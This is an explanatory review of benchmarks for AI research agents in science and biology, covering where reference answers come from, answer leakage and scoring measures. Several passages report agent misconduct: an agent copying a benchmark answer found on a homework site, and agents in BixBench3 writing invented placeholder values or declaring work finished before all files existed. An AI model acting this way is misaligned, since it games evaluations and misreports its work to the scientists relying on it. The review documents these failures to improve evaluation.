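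The benchmark has 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences, made up of 1,134 sub-questions. An agent solves a task only if it gets every sub-question right. Shen and colleagues started with about 5,000 candidate tasks from existing benchmarks, had four leading models try them, and dropped every task on which the models averaged more than 50%. They then ran the remaining tasks in the workspace to confirm that each had a solution, and experts checked that each needed several steps.

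| | Without tools | With tools | Up to 3 steps | 4 to 7 steps | 8 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 41.3% | 58.8% | 38.4% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 35.9% | 57.4% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| Average of all models | 23.3% | 28.3% | 47.4% | 28.0% | 16.4% |

The last three columns are scores with tools. The main finding is that scores drop steeply as tasks get longer, which fits Bragg and colleagues' calculation. The absolute scores mean less, because the filter removed tasks that the models of the time found easy, and all the models in the table now have much stronger successors. Tools also raised scores less than one might expect. GPT-5 made only 3.4 tool calls per task on average, although four out of five tasks have at least four steps, so it must have done much of the work without tools. Weaker models called tools more often and gained little from it. A typical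 model responded to only a third of its error messages, and many models repeated the same failed call.

### How answers leak

Shen and colleagues took their tasks from public benchmarks, including GPQA, so models may have seen the questions during training. This older form of leakage is hard to detect because a memorized answer looks the same in the trace as one the model worked out. The filter probably removed many questions that the four models had memorized, but it doesn't protect against leakage in later models trained on newer copies of the web.

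An agent with live search can also find the answer during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents on six medical benchmarks and distinguished three degrees of leakage. A search may return pages that belong to a benchmark or an exam site, the agent may open a page with the wording of the question, or it may open one with both the question and the answer. In one case, the agent Tongyi Deep Research abandoned its own reasoning and copied an answer it found on the homework site Chegg.

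Tongyi found the explicit answer online for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on medical exams, and for 8% of the medical questions in MMLU. For the other four benchmarks, the share was about 3% or less. When it found the answer, it answered correctly more than 95% of the time on most benchmarks. Other agents may find answers more often. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, while Tongyi's rate on MedQA was under 3%.

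The effect on scores is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate it at up to 4 percentage points, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Tongyi scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches turned up no suspicious pages. This comparison assumes that the two groups are equally difficult. Tongyi also found the explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most two points. On MedQA, the score was higher on the questions without suspicious pages. Agents may search more when a question is hard, which would hide some of the benefit of finding such pages.

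The harness can also leak answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that one official harness for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gave the model solved examples that overlapped with the test questions.

### Defences and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues turn off the internet, which is the most direct way to stop agents from looking up answers during a task. The benchmark then has to supply every program and reference file, so it no longer tests whether an agent can find them. Fa and colleagues consider finding these a major part of applied bioinformatics, although their own tasks mostly leave it out too. Their agents can go online, and several of the datasets come from public tutorials and workshops, so an agent could in principle look up a worked solution.

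Held-out tasks protect against both kinds of leakage as long as nobody publishes them. But outsiders cannot check the questions for errors or repeat the test, and a company that receives the questions through its model's interface must be trusted not to train on them.

Blocking known benchmark sites is easier but leaves gaps. An earlier study looked only for pages on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and Wang and colleagues point out that this misses forums, question banks and teaching sites. Allowing only approved sources is stricter. AstaBench's search tool in effect does this, since it reaches only one collection of papers. But this restriction is hard to apply to commercial research agents with their own search, which are among the products scientists use. Wang and colleagues also recommend publishing an agent's searches and the pages it visited, so that others can look for leaks.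 BixBench3 has a reviewer for web access.

Another approach is to limit the literature by date. For each set of questions, AstaBench hides papers that appeared after the set was created. This keeps search results stable for later agents, but it doesn't help if a model has since trained on the questions. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces DBench-Bio, a benchmark with new questions every month. A language model turns each abstract from a selection of leading biology journals into a question and a reference answer. The same model discards unclear or minor questions and grades the answers from 1 to 5. The first two sets, for December 2025 and January 2026, have 4,231 and 3,791 questions. Agents can search PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, but for the December set they can search only up to 30 November.

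With that restriction, adding a search tool did not significantly improve GPT-5-Mini's performance. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model already knew most of what it found. Agents that alternated between searching and reasoning did somewhat better than the model alone. The result suggests that search helps much less when the answer cannot be looked up, although these questions are of a different kind from those in the medical exams.

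The papers are supposed to be newer than the models, but their dates don't guarantee this. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 all came out in December 2025, so some of the December papers may be older than these models. Many biology papers also appear as preprints months before a journal publishes them, so a model's training data could include their findings.

When questions are generated automatically, a correct answer may be marked wrong. One question is how the compound brusatol slows stomach cancer, and the reference answer is a chain of events that starts with the breakdown of the enzyme P4HA2. A model suggested that brusatol blocks a different pathway, NRF2, which Yang and colleagues count as an error. The paper does not necessarily rule that mechanism out, and a compound can act in more than one way. Three experts checked 200 of the question-and-answer pairs and largely agreed with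 the model's quality ratings, but they did not test whether other answers could also be correct. The questions also change every month, so a higher score in a later month may only mean that the questions were easier.

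## Where the correct answer comes from

DBench-Bio takes its reference answers from paper abstracts. Other biology benchmarks take the answer from an analyst's own work, a known fact about the sample, simulated or altered data, or a program that tests what the agent designed. The source determines which questions a benchmark can include and how often it marks a sound analysis wrong.

### An analyst's recorded conclusion

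*Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that FutureHouse and its partner ScienceMachine built from analyses bioinformaticians had already done. Each of the 53 scenarios contains a hypothesis, the data, the code an analyst used to test the hypothesis, a short summary of the findings, and a verdict of true or false. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted questions from each analysis, and analysts approved, edited or rejected them. A language model then removed duplicates, leaving 296 questions, three to eight per scenario.

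The first scores were poor, even though the workspace came with all the necessary software. Answering in their own words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 17% of the questions right and GPT-4o got 9%. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored below chance when they could decline to answer, because they declined so often. When they had to choose, they scored slightly above chance, about as well as they did from memory without analysing the data. Taking the majority answer from ten runs did not improve the results.

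When BixBench launched, FutureHouse wrote that saturating it would be a major breakthrough. Thirteen months later, *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) listed it among biology benchmarks that were "increasingly saturated". Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the early failures. According to *Speak to a Protein*, a paper about an AI assistant for protein research, experts later corrected faulty reference answers and rewrote or removed ambiguous questions to produce a cleaner set of 50 tasks.

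Anthropic points out that even a carefully checked answer of this kind reflects one analyst's choices. For example, the number of genes that differ in activity between two groups of patients depends on which samples the analyst excluded, which statistical test they ran and where they set the cut-off.

The problem gets worse as analyses get longer. Li and Ho (2026) argue in *GeneBench-Pro* that every extra step gives the agent another chance to make a sound choice that the benchmark's designers did not consider. If a flawless agent has an 80% chance of matching the analyst at each step, it will match at every step only 51% of the time in a three-step analysis and 26% of the time in a six-step one. Part of the benchmark's difficulty would then be guessing what the analyst did.

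### A fact about the sample

BioMysteryBench bases its questions on facts that can be known without analysing the data. For example, a laboratory knows which gene it disabled in its cells, so the agent can be asked to identify that gene from the cells' RNA. In other questions, the agent must identify which organ a set of cells came from, or which two genomes in a collection belong to the parents of a third person. The agent may use any method and is graded only on its final answer.

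A fact can be true without being detectable in the data, so Anthropic required every author to submit a validation notebook, a worked analysis showing that the data support the answer. Writing one is much easier than solving the question. An author who knows which gene is missing, for example, can look directly at that gene, while the agent has to consider thousands. The notebook therefore can't guarantee that anyone could find the answer from scratch.

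Up to five experts then tried each question without the notebook. Anthropic classed 76 questions as human-solvable because at least one expert solved them. Of the 27 that nobody solved, Anthropic removed four as badly constructed and kept 23 as human-difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the solvable questions and 23.5% on the difficult ones. Claude Mythos Preview had the best score on the difficult set, about 30%. These results are from April 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

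The difficult set contains only questions that all five experts on a panel failed. Anthropic presents it as evidence that models sometimes outperform the panel, but the panel's score is zero by selection, so a single correct answer puts a model ahead. Some of the questions may also be less difficult than the set's name implies. If each expert independently has a 20% chance of solving a question, all five will fail it about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

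The solvable set has the opposite bias, because it includes only questions the panel solved, so the panel scores 100% on it. Over all 99 questions, the panel solved 77% and Opus 4.6 averaged about 65%. That comparison favours the panel, which gets credit if any one of up to five experts is right, while the model's score is averaged over single attempts. A fair comparison would need the success rates of individual experts.

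Each model tried every question five times. The table covers only questions that a model solved at least once, and gives the share the model solved reliably and the share it solved only once or twice.

| Model | Question set | Solved 4 or 5 times | Solved once or twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Solvable | 75% | 9% |
| | Difficult | 22% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Solvable | 86% | 9% |
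| | Difficult | 44% | 44% |

The figures for the difficult set are based on very few questions. Those for Opus 4.6 are consistent with only nine solved questions, of which it solved four reliably, four once or twice, and one three times. Mythos Preview, which wrote this breakdown, reached 94% reliability on the solvable set, but its successes on the difficult set were also often unreliable. Researchers working on a real problem have no reference answer to show them which one of five attempts is correct.

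The results also reflect both the model's analysis and its prior knowledge. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 solved some difficult questions by combining live analysis with what it remembered from the literature, where a person would have needed to combine several databases or studies. This ability is useful in a research assistant, but it makes test results harder to interpret, because the answer may have leaked from a public dataset in the model's training data or from a database the agent can search.

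BioMysteryBench's choice of questions is also narrow because a laboratory can be certain which gene it disabled, but not why the cells responded as they did. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent identifies the gene, but it leaves out most of the interpretation that would follow.

### Simulated data

Researchers who simulate a dataset know how every number in it was generated. Li and Ho at OpenAI used this approach for GeneBench, a set of 103 problems in genetics and related fields, and for its 129-problem successor, GeneBench-Pro. The agent gets a short prompt, flawed data files and a quantity to estimate. It has no internet access and has to work out the method itself. The GeneBench-Pro prompt states that the data come from a real experiment and that the quality of the reasoning counts, but the data are simulated and the grader checks only the final values.

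Each problem has three to 13 *decision points*, with a median of six, where a plausible wrong choice changes the later analysis or the answer. Li and Ho estimate that a typical problem would take an unaided expert 10 to 40 hours. Outside reviewers estimated 20 to 40 hours, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026). Li and Ho report no expert baseline, so nobody knows how often an expert would get the accepted answer.

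#### A worked example

One GeneBench problem concerns LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease. In a simulated study, 520 people are invited and each gives a finger-prick reading. Later, 235 of them come to a clinic for a more precise blood test. For 100 of these, the files also contain an older measurement from when they were not taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. The agent has to find which of 60 genetic variants has the strongest link to untreated cholesterol, how much each copy of that variant adds to the cholesterol level, and the average untreated level among everyone invited.

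The clinic readings are misleading because statins, which lower cholesterol, have reduced many of them, and because people with high cholesterol were more likely to attend. Of the fifth of people with the highest finger-prick readings, 76% attended, compared with 15% of the fifth with the lowest. The agent should use the 100 older measurements to estimate each attendee's untreated level, then give more weight to attendees who resemble the people who stayed away. It also has to discard two variants with faulty genetic data, either of which can otherwise look like the strongest signal.

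The reference answer is variant 42, with an effect of 9.96 mg/dL per copy and an average level of 123.09 mg/dL. An agent passes if it names the right variant and comes within 0.40 of the effect and 1.00 of the average.

Li and Ho test such answers with *ablations*, in which they repeat the analysis with a step removed or changed. The altered analysis should still pass if the change is harmless and fail if it introduces a serious mistake.

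| Analysis | Effect per copy (mg/dL) | Average level (mg/dL) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended analysis | 9.96 | 123.09 | Pass |
| Statin correction ignores what people said about their statin use | 9.86 | 123.36 | Pass |
| Statin correction ignores age, sex and body mass index | 10.27 | 123.36 | Pass |
| Statin correction ignores prescription refills | 9.28 | 122.84 | Fail |
| No correction for who attended | 8.28 | 129.65 | Fail |
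| Clinic readings used without either correction | 4.56 | 110.48 | Fail |
| Final genetic comparison ignores age, sex, body mass index and ancestry | 10.63 | 123.09 | Fail |

An agent that skips the check for faulty variants names variant 18 and also fails. GPT-5.5 passed this problem in 42.4% of its runs.

#### Is there really only one defensible answer?

Li and Ho state in *GeneBench* that their ablations verify a single defensible answer for every problem. But the ablations show only that the mistakes the designers thought of lead to different answers. A sound method that nobody thought of could also lead to a different answer.

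In the simulation behind the cholesterol problem, each copy of variant 42 adds 10.8 mg/dL, but an agent that reported this true effect would fail. Li and Ho deliberately grade against the result of the intended analysis, because a finite sample rarely gives back the exact number used to generate it. This is fairer than requiring a value the data do not contain, but it makes the reference answer depend on an analyst's choices again.

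An analyst could also use the finger-prick readings. In Li and Ho's equations, each reading is the person's untreated cholesterol plus random noise, and all 520 people have one. The analyst could therefore compare the readings directly with the genetic data, without correcting for statins or attendance. Over many simulations, the estimates would centre on the true value of 10.8, which is above the accepted range's upper limit of 10.36. Li and Ho reject the readings as being on the wrong scale, but their ablations appear to use only the readings from people who came to the clinic, and they do not report the result for the whole group.

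Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems for GeneBench-Pro, along with the intended solutions, and found several flaws. One reviewer objected that an answer depended on "a particular pipeline not uniquely dictated by the prompt". Another found a defensible way to estimate a population's mixed ancestry that the grader would have rejected. In a third problem, the reference solution implemented a standard statistical method incorrectly, so an agent that used the method properly could have failed. The simulated data for one problem were also wrong, because a faulty formula made the genetic scores of parents and children less alike than they should have been.

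Li and Ho corrected these problems, in some cases by accepting another method and in others by specifying the target more precisely. They withdrew three of the original 103 problems because of fatal flaws and substantially redesigned 54, some only to make them harder. The final benchmark includes 82 problems that outside experts reviewed and 47 that they did not.

A single defensible answer is therefore better understood as a design goal. Outside review probably brings the 82 problems closer to that goal, although the reviewers saw the intended solution rather than finding their own. More precise prompts also help, but they leave less for the agent to decide. Cyrillus Tan, one of the reviewers, noted that a task's wording can greatly affect which analyses seem permissible.

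#### What the scores show

GPT-5.5 passed 25.0% of attempts on GeneBench and 12.0% on the harder GeneBench-Pro. The best result on GeneBench-Pro in June 2026 was 31.5%, from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7%, and the best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 16.0%. OpenAI used its own models to make the problems harder and suspected that this would put its models at a disadvantage, but they still scored highest. OpenAI expected that the benchmark might be saturated by the end of 2026.

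GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on 59 of the problems (45.7%). A faulty reference answer would produce the same result as a very hard problem, so these 59 need the closest checking. The grading is also all or nothing, so an agent that makes six of seven decisions correctly gets the same score as one that goes wrong at the start.

Li and Ho's reading of selected runs suggests that models often detect a problem without acting on it. In one task, the agent estimates the amount of a protein from six of its fragments, two of which give misleading measurements. GPT-5.5 corrected for differences between batches but averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol found that two did not fit the pattern and left them out.

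Problems with longer chains of decisions are harder on average, but the number of decisions predicts difficulty only weakly. On GeneBench, the correlation between the number of decisions and the pass rate was −0.22. GPT-5.5 solved one problem with three decisions in every run, but it solved the cholesterol problem, which also has three, in 42.4% of runs. It solved one problem with seven decisions in half of its runs.

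#### Other simulated worlds

A program that simulates one problem can often produce many more. *AutoSciBench* (2026) describes such programs. One creates a set of DNA fragments that supposedly belong to a single microbe and adds a fragment from another genome. The added fragment resembles the rest in overall composition, but it can be identified by its abundance across samples and its links to other fragments. The reference answer is the fragment the program added, so the answer doesn't depend on a statistical estimate.

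*DrugTargetWorld* (2026) uses simulation to test a longer investigation. It generates a population of 54,000 people with molecular measurements and clinical data such as heart traces, and hides the causes of their heart disease from the agent. The evaluation covers 20 such populations. The agent has up to 30 turns to define the disease from the data, choose its analyses and recommend a drug target. It is scored on several parts of the work, including whether it found the right target, knew in which direction a drug should act, and identified biases in the data. It loses points for recommending a misleading target that would do harm. Scoring these parts separately gives more information than a single pass or fail, but the designers still have to decide how much each part counts.

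All these benchmarks are limited by their simulated data, which contain the complications their designers chose to include but not the unexpected ones found in real data. Li and Ho acknowledge that their problems do not reproduce the missing documentation, scale or peculiarities of real studies.

### Real data with altered labels

Researchers can keep more of the complexity of real data by starting with a real dataset and changing it themselves. For example, they can remove each sample's tissue label and use the removed labels as the reference answers. They can also shuffle some of the labels, since they will know which ones are wrong.

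CompBioBench, from Genentech and Roche, uses this approach along with synthetic data and real data with synthetic additions. Its paper, *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology*, describes 100 tasks covering areas such as gene activity, human genetics and single-cell analysis. Experts selected the questions so that each has one correct answer and takes several steps. Unlike BixBench, it gives the agent an almost empty workspace, so the agent has to find and install the software and reference data it needs.

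| Agent | All tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 83% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 82% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 81% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 78% | Not given |

With 100 tasks, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the overall scores do not reliably rank these agents. The agents differ more on the hardest tasks, but those make up only part of the set.

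GPT-5.4 scored 83% here and 19.0% on GeneBench, in results published the same month. The tests used different tools, and GeneBench's long chains of decisions probably explain much of the gap. But finding a removed label also leaves much more room for error than estimating an effect to within 4%, because several imperfect methods may lead to the same label.

Agents need web access to fetch tools, but this access is a greater risk for altered data than for simulated data because the original dataset may still be online with its labels intact. Agents could also find published solutions. Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* warns that people have uploaded records of solved tasks and tells participants to make sure their agents do not use them.

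The added data may also differ from the real data in some unintended way, so an agent could find the change without understanding the biology. As with BioMysteryBench, the method works best for questions about what a sample is or what somebody did to it. Removing a label does not create a reference answer to a question the original researchers could not answer.

### A program that tests the design

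Some tasks have too many good answers for a reference answer to list them all. PCR, for example, copies a chosen stretch of DNA, and two short pieces of DNA called primers mark where the copying starts and ends. Many primer pairs may work equally well, so Laurent and colleagues check primers in LABBench2 with a verifier, a program that simulates the reaction and tests whether the agent's pair would copy the right stretch.

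Each kind of sequence task has its own verifier. For cloning, the agent must submit a complete plan, including the materials and every step, in a simple fixed format that a program can read. The verifier checks the individual parts, then simulates the whole procedure to test whether it would produce the requested DNA. The plan does not have to resemble the one an expert would have written.

A different but valid design can pass, which avoids the main weakness of BixBench. The score also depends less on wording than it would with a model grader. Primer design was among the sequence tasks on which models scored lowest.

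A verifier is only as reliable as its rules. If they are too strict, reasonable designs fail, as some of the Bioinfoysis agent's answers did. If they are too loose, designs that would not work in practice can pass. A plan could also fail because it does not follow the required format, even if its biology is sound.

Even a perfect simulation would leave out the physical experiment. Laurent and colleagues note that LABBench2 does not test this step, in which a reaction can fail because of a contaminated sample or a handling mistake. Verifiers also need a clear test of success, such as whether two primers would copy a piece of DNA. No program can check whether an agent has correctly explained how metformin works.

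### What each source can score

The choice of source is partly a trade-off between realistic questions and certain answers. An analyst's conclusion can cover almost any question that people have investigated, but it is the least certain source. The others give more certain answers to fewer kinds of questions. Benchmark designers usually use rubrics for written interpretations that none of these sources can cover.

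| Source of the answer | Example | What it can score | What it cannot score | How a sound answer can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst's conclusion | BixBench | Whether the agent reaches the same result from real research data | Whether a different result is also valid | The agent makes a different but defensible choice |
| A known fact about the sample | BioMysteryBench | Whether the agent identifies an organ, a virus or a disabled gene, even if experts could not | Explanations of why something happened | The recorded fact is wrong, or the data do not determine it |
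| Simulated data | GeneBench-Pro | A chain of statistical decisions that ends in a number | How the agent handles complications the designers did not include | A valid method gives a number outside the accepted range |
| Altered real data | CompBioBench | Whether the agent recovers a missing label or finds a change | Questions whose answers nobody knew beforehand | The altered data also support another answer |
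| A program that tests the design | LABBench2's primer and cloning tasks | Any design that works under the program's rules | Whether the design works in a laboratory | The program's rules exclude a workable design |

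## Scoring a whole analysis against a published study

BixBench tests an agent on one conclusion at a time. BixBench3 (Koch and colleagues), which Edison Scientific released in August 2026, requires the agent to produce the data files behind an entire study and compares each one with the file the original researchers published. It covers 20 studies and 138 output files. The benchmark imitates a common way of delegating work, in which a scientist chooses the question and methods and an agent carries out the analysis.

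Koch and colleagues accepted a study only if its raw data were public, at least four of its results files were available, and the analysis could run on a 32-processor computer within 24 hours. Agents screened the papers and drafted the tasks for people to review. Koch and colleagues then ran several models on each task and fixed the problems this exposed in the prompt, the data or the grading. The rules favour well-documented studies, and 16 of the 20 studies measure gene activity.

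### One task from start to finish

One task comes from a study that compared normal *C. elegans* roundworms with two mutant strains that lack a working copy of the gene *tcer-1*. The researchers measured messenger RNA, which reflects how active each gene is, and small RNAs, some of which silence genes. The agent has to work out how losing *tcer-1* changes both kinds of RNA, and which genes become more active as the small RNAs that target them become scarcer.

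The prompt begins with general rules and the research objective, followed by method guidance that specifies the programs, several version numbers and settings, and the cut-offs. For example, a gene counts as changed if its activity at least doubles in both mutants or at least halves in both, with an adjusted p-value below 0.05. The prompt ends with a list of the 14 files to produce, including their exact names and columns. The agent must also write a methods report that discloses any skipped step or substituted program.

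The workspace has 128 GB of memory, a 500 GB disk, and common Python and R packages, but the agent has to install most of the specialised programs itself. A run ends after 24 hours or 5,000 messages. The agent can download software from the standard package sites without approval. For anything else, it submits a web address and a reason, and a language model approves or refuses the request. The model can approve a program's source code or a reference genome, but it has to refuse the original paper, its supplements and any processed results. This lowers the risk that the agent will find the answers online.

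Koch and colleagues arrange the output files of each study in a dependency graph, which records which files an analyst needs in order to make the others. The worm study's 14 files fall into five groups:

| Output files | Number | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts of mRNA and of small RNA in every sample | 2 | Raw sequencing data |
| Differences between each mutant and normal worms, for mRNA and for small RNA | 2 | The amounts |
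| Lists of genes and small RNAs that at least doubled or halved in both mutants | 4 | The differences |
| Small RNAs matched with the mRNA of the genes they target, one file per mutant | 2 | Both sets of amounts |
| Lists of genes whose small RNA fell while the mRNA rose, or the reverse | 4 | The matched files |

If the agent makes an early mistake in processing the small-RNA data, the error can therefore affect ten of the 14 files: the small-RNA amounts, the differences, two of the lists, and all six files that combine small RNA with mRNA.

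### Four measures of agreement

A program grades each output file with one or more of four measures, depending on what the file contains.

To check whether the right genes or samples are present, the program calculates an F1 score for the rows or columns. If the agent's file has A entries, the published file has B, and S entries appear in both, then

F1 = 2S / (A + B).

If the published file lists 100 genes and the agent lists 110, of which 95 match, the F1 score is 190/210, or 0.90. Missing and extra genes both lower the score.

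For numerical values, the program uses Lin's concordance correlation coefficient. With x for the agent's values and y for the published ones, it is

CCC = 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²).

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of values rise and fall together, and var is the variance, or spread, of each set. Unlike ordinary correlation, Lin's coefficient accounts for differences in scale. If the published values are 1, 2 and 3 and the agent's are 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1, but Lin's coefficient is only 0.57 because each of the agent's values is too high by 1. The program takes logarithms first where appropriate.

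Some files assign labels, such as a cell type for each cell. For these, the program calculates F1 separately for each label and averages the results, which gives the macro F1:

macro F1 = (F1 of label 1 + … + F1 of label k) / k.

Macro F1 gives every label equal weight, which stops an agent from scoring well by ignoring rare labels. If 90 cells are T cells and 10 are B cells, an agent that labels them all T cells gets 90% of the labels right. But its F1 is 0.95 for T cells and 0 for B cells, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

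The last measure, overlap F1, compares regions of the genome, such as the places where a protein binds to DNA. Two analyses rarely put the ends of a region at exactly the same positions, so the program counts two regions as a match if they overlap by enough, for example by a minimum share of each region's length. This rule varies from file to file. The program then uses the same F1 formula as for rows and columns.

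The program multiplies a file's measures to get its score, and the file passes if the score is at least 0.80. A table of gene activity might need an F1 score for its rows, another for its columns and Lin's coefficient for its values. If all three are 0.93, the file passes with 0.93³ = 0.804, but if all three are 0.92, it fails with 0.779. The standard is stricter for files with several measures, because a file with only one needs just 0.80 to pass.

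A task's score is the share of its files that pass, and the benchmark score is the average over the 20 tasks. Koch and colleagues list only four files for nine of the tasks, so each of those files counts 3.5 times as much toward the benchmark score as a file in the worm study.

### Where the pass mark comes from

The pass mark should separate files that support the original biological interpretation from files that do not. To set it, Koch and colleagues asked experts to compare 25 output files with the published versions and rate them from 1 to 5. A 4 meant there were real discrepancies but the main interpretation still held, while a 3 meant the differences were large enough to change the biological conclusions. The ratings agreed fairly well with the program's scores (rank correlation 0.76).

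Koch and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.80, the average score of the files that experts rated 4 or 5. Unless all of those files scored exactly 0.80, some scored lower, and the benchmark would fail files that an expert had found good enough. If the scores were spread evenly around the average, about half of these files would fail. A supplementary figure plots the 25 scores by rating, but Koch and colleagues do not report how often the result from the pass mark differs from the experts' judgment.

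A benchmark score of 0.48 could therefore understate how much of an agent's work is usable. Files that pass despite a rating of 3 or lower would make it overstate that amount. All 25 files came from one model, GLM 5.2, so the ratings are weak evidence about mistakes more typical of other models.

### Results, data size and cost

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at launch, with 0.48, narrowly ahead of Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. Koch and colleagues have since added newer models to their leaderboard. The table shows a selection from it as of late November 2026.

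| Model | Score | Average cost per task | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.523 | $59.27 | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.502 | $42.33 | September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.492 | $44.23 | September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | $33.88 | August |
| Kimi K3 | 0.470 | $15.34 | August |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.470 | $13.46 | September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.406 | $41.17 | August |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.369 | $1.18 | September |
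| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.248 | $129.14 | August |

The best score has risen by only 0.043 since August, less than the 0.05 that a single task is worth. At launch, each model attempted each task only once, so the small gaps near the top are weak evidence of which model is better.

More expensive models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive and came tenth of the 13 at launch, while Kimi K3 came second at about an eighth of the price. The average run processed 102 million tokens, and the largest used 1.07 billion. Models that scored at least 0.40 averaged 28 to 179 million tokens per task, while weaker models averaged 8 to 285 million.

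Scores dropped most sharply on large datasets. The launch results average 0.37 for tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 for 50 to 100 GB, and 0.10 above that. These averages imply that only about three of the 20 studies have more than 100 GB, and those may be hard for other reasons too.

The effect of longer analyses is less clear. On average, 30% of the files made directly from raw data passed, compared with 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those three or more steps away. Koch and colleagues emphasise the low rate for the longest analyses, and six of the 13 models did significantly worse there. But if errors simply accumulated, the files two steps away would not have the highest pass rate. One possible reason is that a comparison can cancel an earlier error. If an agent overestimates a gene's activity by the same factor in every sample, its table of amounts will be wrong, but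 the ratio between mutant and normal worms will be right. Small errors matter more in lists with a cut-off. If the cut-off is a twofold change, a gene that changed 2.02-fold in the paper and 1.98-fold in the agent's analysis drops off the list.

Models with similar overall scores often succeeded on different tasks. Koch and colleagues see this as evidence that the models have different expertise and blind spots. Their example is a fruit fly study on which GLM 5.2 scored 0.50 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.25, but that study has only four output files, so the difference is one file.

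### How the runs failed

Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review every run and tag it with any of ten types of failure for which there was concrete evidence.

| Type of failure | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Setup failure | Could not get a necessary program or reference file to work |
| Misread input | Confused the samples or misunderstood the data |
| Wrong method | Used a different method from the prescribed one |
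| Wrong settings | Used the right method with the wrong parameters, comparisons or filters |
| Incomplete data | Left out samples, conditions or features such as genes |
| Wrong format | Gave a file the wrong name, location, columns or units |
| Invented data | Wrote made-up, empty or placeholder values instead of real results |
| Early stop | Ran out of time, or declared the work finished before writing every file |
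| Inefficient analysis | Repeated completed steps or did not run jobs in parallel |
| Retry loop | Kept trying nearly the same failing command |

Early stops and retry loops were about twice as common in the worst quarter of runs as in all runs. Of the 65 best runs, one stopped early and none got stuck in a loop. Setup failures, incomplete data and invented data were also more common in poor runs. Wrong settings were less common in them, probably because an agent has to get fairly far before its settings matter.

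Models with more tags tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.92). But GPT-5.5 received the grades along with each run's record, and a low grade may have prompted it to look harder for faults. The tags are useful descriptions of what happened, but they are not independent evidence of why a model scored badly.

Invented data may be the most worrying failure for a scientist who delegates an analysis. The tag covers both obvious placeholders and values that hide a failed step. A file with invented data will usually fail the benchmark because its values do not match the published ones. A scientist working on new data has no published file to compare with and would have to find the problem in the code or the methods report.

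Formatting errors had a large effect on Claude Opus 5's ranking. In a plant study, the prompt specified column names such as "col0_gene_id", but the model named the columns after plant strains, such as "Col-0", so the grading program treated them as missing. Opus 5 made similar errors in two other studies, including the worm study, and finished seventh with 0.406. Without those three tasks, it would have come second with 0.455, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.458.

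The three tasks were relatively easy for a model that followed the format. The published averages imply that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 0.60 on them and Opus 5 about 0.13. The penalty is fair in that the prompt gave the exact names and a wrong column name can break the next program in a pipeline. But a biologist could correct the names in minutes, so the low score is poor evidence of how well Opus 5 analyses data.

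### When the published file is the standard

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that prescribing the method is a limitation. It solves much of the problem BixBench had with defensible choices, but it also removes those choices from the test. BixBench3 therefore measures whether an agent can carry out a plan, not whether it would have chosen a good plan or a question worth asking.

The benchmark also inherits any errors in the original studies. If the researchers made a mistake, an agent that avoids it may lose points. If their methods section leaves out a setting, the agent has to guess, and a reasonable guess may differ from the setting they used. Koch and colleagues cite 16 of the 20 studies as preprints, so some of the reference files may come from studies that no journal has peer reviewed.

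The selection rules do not require anyone to reproduce a study's published files before it enters the benchmark, so a perfect score may be impossible. Because Koch and colleagues report no expert baseline, nobody knows how close a skilled bioinformatician with the same instructions would get.

### Scoring the claim instead of the files

Two benchmarks from the biology software company LatchBio instead leave the method open and score only the final scientific claim. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpatialBench-Long, which has 24 tasks on where genes are active within a tissue. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced its companion, which has 21 tasks on data from individual cells.

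One spatial task concerns lung cancer in mice. The agent gets maps of gene activity in the original tumours and their metastases, along with genetic marks that record which cancer cells descend from which. It must find the parts of the original tumour most closely related to the metastases and choose, from a fixed list, the biological programs that are more or less active there. The correct answers include low oxygen and scarring, but the grader rejects collagen deposition, which is also plausible. The agent can use any method, but it passes only if its whole final answer meets the grader's criteria.

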